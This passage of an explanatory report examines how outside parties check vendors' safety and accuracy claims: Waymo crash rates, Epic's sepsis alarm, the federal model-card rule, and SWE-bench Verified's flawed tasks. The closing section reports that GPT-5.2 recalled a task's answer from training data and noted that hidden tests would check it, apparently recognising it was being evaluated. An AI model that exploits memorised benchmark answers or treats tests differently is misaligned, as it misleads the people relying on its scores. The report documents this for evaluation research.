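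Finally, the human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for judging whether replacing today's drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries. Sober and attentive drivers would be a higher standard, but Waymo says nobody knows how many miles they drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate from public data.

### What zero crashes can prove

Waymo's cars drove 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles and 8.6 million in Atlanta without a recorded crash that killed or seriously injured anyone. Waymo lists both results as a 100% reduction, but the true rate of such crashes is unlikely to be zero in either city, and readers need to know how high it could be.

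Suppose these crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving m miles without one is then e^(−rm). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would make a crash-free record even less likely. Setting e^(−rm) = 0.05 gives rm = ln 20, which is about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/m.

For Los Angeles, the bound is 3/67.1, or 0.045 serious crashes per million miles. The human rate is 0.15, so Waymo's rate there is very probably at least 70% lower. For Atlanta, the bound is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22, so the record there is too short to rule out that the cars are worse than human drivers on this measure. The error bars on Waymo's charts reflect this difference between the cities, but the percentages alone do not.

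Deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper from the research organisation RAND whose abstract Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. RAND calculated that this would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, reported in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, the distance falls to about 252 million miles.

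### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars

Waymo has now driven about that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of waiting vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists this as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody inside. The second was the Tempe collision, in which another car struck the fallen motorcyclist less than a second later and its driver fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death. A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).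 That crash came after the June cut-off, and Dallas is not one of the five areas.

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison, but its other figures limit how many fatal crashes there could have been. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a death or serious injury than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 58 such crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo, so at most three of Waymo's crashes were fatal.

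RAND's rate is not quite comparable with Waymo's figures, because it measures people killed per mile, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in a crash, whoever was at fault. A better comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Its researchers counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving on roads other than freeways, in four of Waymo's five areas. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

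Two crashes against six is encouraging, but a driver whose true average was six would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. The figure of six is also rough, because it covers whole urban areas, including fast roads that Waymo's cars may seldom use. The evidence on injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, criticised Waymo for implying that it was already saving lives. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, he estimated that the company might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week at the time, and its fleet has since grown far faster than he assumed. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports more than four million miles a week. But each death raises the distance required. After two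 deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is about 6.3 divided by the miles driven, instead of 3 divided by the miles driven, and meeting RAND's standard would take about 578 million miles. At its present pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027 if nobody else died.

### An outside count by the Insurance Institute

Waymo's critics have had good reason to want someone outside the company to calculate its safety figures. Even *The Argument*'s "We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers", which defends the company's figures, concedes that they would be more credible from another source. In July 2026, IIHS researchers published an independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using the federal crash reports for all companies from July 2021 to December 2024.

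Much of the researchers' work was cleaning the data. The federal files held 1,692 records, but companies often file several reports on one crash, and two companies may report the same one. After removing the duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

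Most of these were too minor to compare with police data, because the federal order covered even light contact until June 2025. The researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, so unlike Waymo, they did not need to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

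The Waymo cars studied had driven about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For injury crashes alone, it was 81% lower, almost the same as the 82% Waymo itself reported, although the researchers' injury crash rates for both Waymo and human drivers were less than half of those in Waymo's own analysis. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, such close agreement makes it unlikely that either result comes from one bad assumption.

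The city figures agree less well:

| Area | Waymo's data: million miles | Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | IIHS study: million miles | Police-reportable crashes | Rate, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 71% lower | 28.2 | 31 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 90% lower | 16.0 | 25 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 65% lower | 5.2 | 6 | 71% lower |
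| Austin | 21.1 | 84% lower | 0.6 | 2 | 3% higher |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 87% lower | – | – | – |
| All | 271.3 | 82% lower | 50.0 | 64 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure means very little. By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, the cars would have looked about 50% safer than people. Waymo's later figure for Austin covers 38 times as many miles.

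The San Francisco result is harder to explain. The IIHS human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city. Waymo's method raises the human rate to reflect those streets, and the IIHS method does not. The two comparisons also count different crashes. Waymo points out in its release notes that police in California record relatively few crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. The IIHS data fit that explanation, since 53% of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, against 29% in Phoenix. If the IIHS comparison is limited to injury crashes, Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 76% lower than the human rate, although that figure is based on only five crashes.

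Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because they have no passengers to hurt. About half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody in them. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that crashes that set off airbags, which deploy whether or not the car is empty, are down by as much as injury crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all companies. In the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only cars with someone inside raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These percentages don't measure how often the cars crash.

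The IIHS study's analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies themselves wrote the crash descriptions. Jang had an AI model read these descriptions and found that they often leave out important facts. In 20 of 112 crashes where a separate field recorded an airbag going off, the model classified the crash as one where nobody would have called the police, because the description never mentioned the airbag. The descriptions also tended to leave unclear which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only seven.

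Companies can also deliberately leave out information. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. *Bloomberg's Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers? (2026)* reports that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the crash. Cruise later settled with NHTSA over its incomplete reports. There is no sign that Waymo has done anything similar. Hiding an injury crash on a public street would be risky, since other people usually know about it. A company could more easily misstate its mileage, because only it has the logs.

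### Why nobody can calculate another company's rate

The IIHS researchers calculated a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company released the mileage they needed. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. The study found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Amazon-owned Zoox. Ten crashes could be a poor record or an excellent one, depending on the miles driven. As IIHS explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it is impossible to know how common crashes are for these companies' vehicles without the mileage.

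Some companies disclose even less. Tesla redacts most of the useful information in its federal crash reports, including the description of what happened, according to Understanding AI. In China, the robotaxi service Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data to compare with that figure.

Jang avoided the need for mileage data by comparing types of crash. If a company's cars rarely run into the vehicle in front, such crashes will be a small share of its total, however far the cars have driven. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The ratio gives some indication of how the cars fail but doesn't measure how often they crash, because a company whose cars crashed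 ten times as often in the same proportions would get the same result.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place. They also want cleaner crash data, because three people reading hundreds of descriptions cannot keep up with growing fleets. A June 2025 amendment to the reporting rules already removed many minor incidents from the reports. But some types of minor crash still require a report and others do not, so Waymo has stopped publishing the comparison with human driving that covered crashes of every severity.

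### Freeways and new software

Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate result. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 incident to November 5. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that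 year.

Waymo stressed that the construction incident caused no collisions or injuries. For the same reason, a crash count would not have revealed it, even if the count had included freeways. A car can enter closed roads many times before it hits a worker, and a regulator who waited for crash data would learn of the danger only after somebody was hurt. Crash counts also did not reveal that cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, a problem that led Waymo to recall its software in December 2025.

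The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo says that studies of older safety features, such as automatic braking, pool different products in the same way, and that splitting the miles would make the results less certain. Both points are true, but a passenger rides with the current version. At Waymo's average rate, a new release running on the whole fleet for two weeks, or about eight million miles, would have about five injury crashes. Ten or more would happen by chance only about one time in twenty, so ten would be a sensible alarm level. Yet a release twice as dangerous would stay below ten more than a third of the time. The crash record can reveal a disastrous update quickly, but a moderately worse one might take months to detect.

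### Waymo's safety case and its audit

For new releases, Waymo relies on its safety case, an assurance case whose main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. In *Building a credible case for safety*, Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe it as a formal account of how the company decides that a car can use public roads without a human driver. Waymo's engineers break the main claim into hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving, and the operations around it, such as the remote staff who help when a car is unsure. They then set criteria for each hazard and gather evidence.

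Before a release goes to Waymo's whole fleet, staff from different parts of the company compare its performance with targets set in advance and make a recommendation to the Safety Board, which gives final approval (Victor, 2021). Some of the evidence comes from simulation. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo can use such tests to examine rare dangers before anyone is at risk. But outsiders would need Waymo's simulator to repeat them, and the results depend on how realistically it models other road users.

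In 2025, the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme. It reviewed Waymo's policies for making claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check whether they followed those policies. Waymo reports that the programme met an industry guide to assessing safety cases and an international standard for assurance cases. A separate audit of the remote staff included a site visit of several days. These audits are evidence that Waymo has a sound procedure and follows it. The auditors did not test the cars or independently establish that the risk is acceptable, and even a company that follows a good procedure can approve a car that drives into a construction zone.

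In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman argues that an independent outsider must check that a manufacturer's own safety team has not approved a release it should have stopped, because cost and schedule pressures affect every company, however good its intentions. In a later exchange on his site, he called Waymo's safety claims overstated and said it would be years before anyone knows the net effect of robotaxis on safety.

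Waymo replies that its safety case, not its crash comparison, is meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough. It also cites a RAND study, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. The IIHS results on injuries support Waymo against the charge of overstatement, at least for the places and years they cover. Koopman's argument about independence is harder to answer, because Waymo's own board still approves each release. After the construction incident, a state regulator took the cars off California's freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company itself suspended freeway rides in the other markets where it offered them.

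## The Epic sepsis alarm: a vendor's figures against a hospital's own test

Anyone can recalculate Waymo's crash rates from the files on its website. A hospital that buys a prediction tool usually gets a summary of the vendor's results without the data behind them, but it can test the tool on its own patients' records. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this in 2021 for the Epic Sepsis Model and found it much less accurate than Epic had reported.

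Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection, in which the organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital have it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell early sepsis from other illnesses. Epic Systems sells patient-record software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018, Epic released a model that uses information already in the record to update each patient's risk score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any outside team had published a large test.

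### The Michigan test

Epic reported the model's accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Epic's figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

An external validation tests a model on data from a place or period that its developer did not use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports one covering 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan's own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers had the model's scores and knew which patients later developed sepsis, so they did not need to see inside the model. The model's AUC was 0.63.

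They also worked out what would have happened if the hospital had sent an alert at every score of 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommended range:

- 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis
- the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 (18%)
- 843 of those 6,971 involved sepsis, so about one alert in eight was right
- the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%.

Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one and get fewer false alarms. It also said the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model.

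The objection about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than 67% of cases. The AUC covers every possible threshold, so no choice of threshold would have improved it. The objection about tuning is stronger, since a model adjusted to local patients may well perform better. But if the model needs tuning, a hospital could not expect Epic's published accuracy just by switching it on.

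Epic and the researchers both cited the same 183 patients, who had sepsis and would have triggered an alert, but whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly. Epic presented them as people the model might have saved from being overlooked. The researchers pointed out that they made up only 7% of sepsis cases. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each of these patients.

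Whether that is worth the effort depends on what staff do with an alert. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, showed emergency doctors and pharmacists an early sepsis warning for only some patients. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. An alarm that is often wrong can still speed up treatment if a pharmacist is ready to act on it, but the Michigan results are no evidence that it would do so on a busy ward without one.

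### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that replaced the original's fixed-weight formula with a combination of many small decision trees. Each hospital can adjust the new version using data from its own past patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic also trained it on Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition of sepsis that requires both a suspected infection and signs of failing organs.

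Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) reported the largest outside test so far in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each switched to the new version. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

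| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Patients without sepsis who triggered no alert | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

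This time the independent results were close to Epic's own figures, which were AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The new version also outperformed the original at all four systems, where the original's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84. But Wong and colleagues' cited source for the company's figures is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees, which other hospitals cannot consult.

Even with the better model, at least 74% of the patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis. The model also cannot give a reliable score during a patient's first hour in hospital until a blood count is available, and some patients develop sepsis before then. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases developed that early, and the researchers left them out. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases there, so a buyer who saw only the 60% figure would overestimate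 how many cases it catches.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, nearly three years after its replacement came out.

### Why accuracy changes from one hospital to another

Epic and the Michigan team could have reached such different results in 2021 without either making a mistake. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

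Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices differ between hospitals and between departments. A model trained on those onset times also learns to predict when doctors will notice sepsis, but an alarm is most useful for the patients they overlook. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

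The model's inputs can also include doctors' own actions. The original version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score rises at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at three o'clock. The model would be credited with predicting sepsis almost three hours early, even though the doctor already suspected it. In a 2024 study, Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan measured this effect. The original version had an AUC of 0.62 when they counted all scores from before patients met the definition. When they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

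The new version does much better on this test. Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But doctors' actions can affect the outcome as well as the inputs. As the researchers applied Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to place those orders can help its own prediction count as correct, while a patient whose sepsis nobody treats never counts as a missed case. The researchers found no change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. However, all four systems had already been using alerts from the original version, so the researchers had no period without alerts for comparison.

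The mix of patients also affects how well the model performs. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, and the model seems better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres that treat more complicated cases. Their patients also stay longer, so the model scores them more often, with a median of 93 scores per patient at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. A patient without sepsis who is scored more often is more likely to cross the threshold by chance.

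Finally, the result depends on how long after an alert the tester waits for sepsis to appear, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the figures for either a short or a long wait. If an alert counts as right only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff at the four systems would have to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case. If sepsis at any later point in the stay counts, they would have to respond to between 4 and 8.

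### What an alert means when sepsis is rare

Two standard measures describe an alarm at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the illness who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without it who do not. As with the infection program described earlier, the share of alerts that are right also depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the illness:

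share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Two hypothetical hospitals each use an alarm with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, as in Oregon, on 10,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts | 120 | 600 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,800 | 9,000 |
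| False alerts | 1,176 | 1,080 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 9% | 36% |

About one in three alerts at the second hospital identifies a case of sepsis, compared with one in eleven at the first, where nurses may reasonably start to give them less attention.

A hospital often can't predict how its alarm will perform by combining the vendor's sensitivity and specificity with its own prevalence, as the 2026 results show. Combining Michigan's specificity of 83% with MetroHealth's prevalence of 1.8% predicts that only 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would be right. The actual figure was 20%, because the model was much better at ruling out sepsis among MetroHealth's patients. The right threshold also varies between hospitals. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of the scorable cases at Michigan, but Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share, so a hospital that copied another's setting could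 get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

### The federal model card

From the start of 2025, a US rule required makers of certified health software to give users some of the information needed to spot such problems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, sets the certification standards. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals need certified records software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Federal Register (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals reported having such software.

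ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, covers any tool in certified software that learns from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers did not have to include such tools. If they did, they had to supply enough information for users to judge whether the tools were fair, valid, effective and safe. The rule calls the items "source attributes", and there are 31 of them for a predictive tool. They include:

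- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use, the patients it is meant for, and uses it is not meant for
- known risks and limits
- the data used to train and test it
- how the developer validated it, including on outside data, and how well it performed
- how the developer will monitor and update it.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that this information had to be in plain language and accessible from within the software, on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools. ONC calls the resulting document a model card, a term it borrowed from AI research.

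Such a card would not by itself have exposed the problem with the original sepsis model, because Epic already had an information sheet, and the accuracy figure on it did not hold up at Michigan. But a card that honestly described how Epic had defined sepsis would have given a specialist reason to doubt the figure, and an entry on external validation would have shown how little outside testing there had been.

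In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model card requirement along with much else. ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but the final rule still drops model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the display of source attributes, the duty to manage a tool's risks, and the duty to keep both up to date. The projected savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, not for model cards alone.

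ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards. It knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also argued that the expected benefits had not appeared, that technology companies outside the certification programme faced no such requirement, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation. In the final rule, it added that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

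A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the committees that choose a hospital's software and oversee its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. The California Department of Justice (2026) argued in its comments that if hospitals find the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. It cited a health AI company's settlement with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products, as a reason not to rely on what vendors choose to disclose.

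ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a nurse who sees an alert needs to examine the patient, not read about training data. But that is a poor reason to withhold the information from the people who decide whether to buy the alarm and where to set its threshold. The lack of evidence that anyone opened a card is also weak support for ending the requirement, because hospitals have little reason to publish records of card use and the requirement had been in force for only a year when ONC proposed to end it.

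### What hospitals check for themselves

Few studies have measured whether hospitals read these disclosures. California's Department of Justice began asking hospitals about their decision-making software in 2022, before the cards existed. Many replied that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and that they generally could not see how vendors had built their models. In a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies that promotes responsible AI, about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. However, members of such a group may value transparency more than other organizations do, and respondents who rated it as important may still not read the disclosures.

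Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models, and that most of these got them from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked the accuracy of at least some of them on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test, so patients at small, poor hospitals are the most likely to depend on a vendor's figure that nobody has checked locally.

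The FDA's public records are only a partial substitute. Many prediction tools inside patient-record software fall outside its review of medical devices, as Nonalgorithmic notes. The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for devices it clears, but these are often thin. John Lin and colleagues examined the summaries of 691 AI devices in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. Nearly half did not state the study's design, more than half did not state the amount of training data, and about 95% gave no demographic information about the patients. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, another 2025 study, scored 1,012 devices on 17 items. The average score was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries reported no measure of performance. The FDA's reviewers see more than the public does, so a thin summary doesn't mean that the device is bad, but a hospital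 cannot use it to judge whether the device was tested on patients like its own.

After December 28, a hospital that wants the information in a model card will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. A large hospital chain can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals log how often staff override a tool, and cites a Medicare trial of AI for approving treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians approved more than half of those the AI had not. This is known only because the government kept records and a lawsuit made them public.

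A hospital can test a sepsis alarm on its own patients without access to the model's code. It can record the scores for several months without showing them to staff, decide which patients had sepsis, and compare the scores with those findings. Hiding the scores prevents the alerts from influencing doctors' orders. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not test the new version this way because they already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

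The main obstacle for a small hospital is that it has too few sepsis cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about 92 patients with sepsis, or about 4,600 visits at a prevalence of 2%. Measuring it to within 5 points takes about 370 patients with sepsis, or 18,500 visits. MetroHealth had more than 100,000 visits in about a year, but a hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need almost four years for the more precise test, and Epic could replace the model before the test was finished. Someone with clinical training also has to check at least a sample of the records, because automatic definitions of sepsis don't always agree with a doctor's review.

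## SWE-bench Verified: how a standard coding test stopped measuring what it claimed

A company choosing an AI coding assistant could test it on the company's own old bugs, much as the Michigan researchers tested the sepsis alarm on their own patients, but looking up a published score is easier. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, who routinely used outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. For about eighteen months, the standard coding score came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI helped create in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark because higher scores no longer meant better programming.

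### How the benchmark grades a patch

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built the original benchmark, described in *SWE-bench* (2023), from the public histories of 12 Python projects. Each of its 2,294 tasks starts with an issue (a bug report or change request) that the project's programmers later dealt with. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of edits to the code).

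Two sets of tests, both hidden from the model, decide whether the patch succeeds. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything they cover. A patch has to pass every test in both sets, and a model's score is the share of tasks it solves. Nobody has to read the patches, so testing a new model takes fairly little work. The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the tasks.

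This design is weak because the projects' programmers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, not to grade other people's. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, about a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning with an exact wording, so a patch that only made the setting work would fail. The programmers had agreed on that wording in a discussion that the model is not given.

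### The 2024 screening

OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to remove tasks like this one. They screened 1,699 of the original tasks, and three developers separately rated each one from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were. OpenAI excluded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 "Verified" tasks from the remainder.

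GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks could explain some of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. Most of the remaining tasks were small. The developers estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

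OpenAI published all the developers' ratings, so outsiders could check them. It also warned that the internet text used to train models probably included some of the tasks.

### The 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

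The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82:

- in about 49, the tests insisted on details of the code that the issue never mentioned
- in about 26, the tests checked for extra behaviour that the issue never mentioned
- about 7 had other faults.

One task of the first kind comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In a task of the second kind, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmers had fixed three problems at once. The tests cover all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

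The 138 tasks were the hardest for a strong model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the 500. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The number of flawed tasks may be higher, because the engineers did not examine the other 362. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, since a wrong patch that passes is counted as a success.

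Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published this result without saying which tasks were flawed. Outsiders therefore cannot use the 2026 audit to recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks, although they can study the 2024 ratings task by task.

### Evidence of contamination

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. OpenAI first noticed it when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which is not requested in the issue. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. It also wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour, so it had apparently identified the task as a test.

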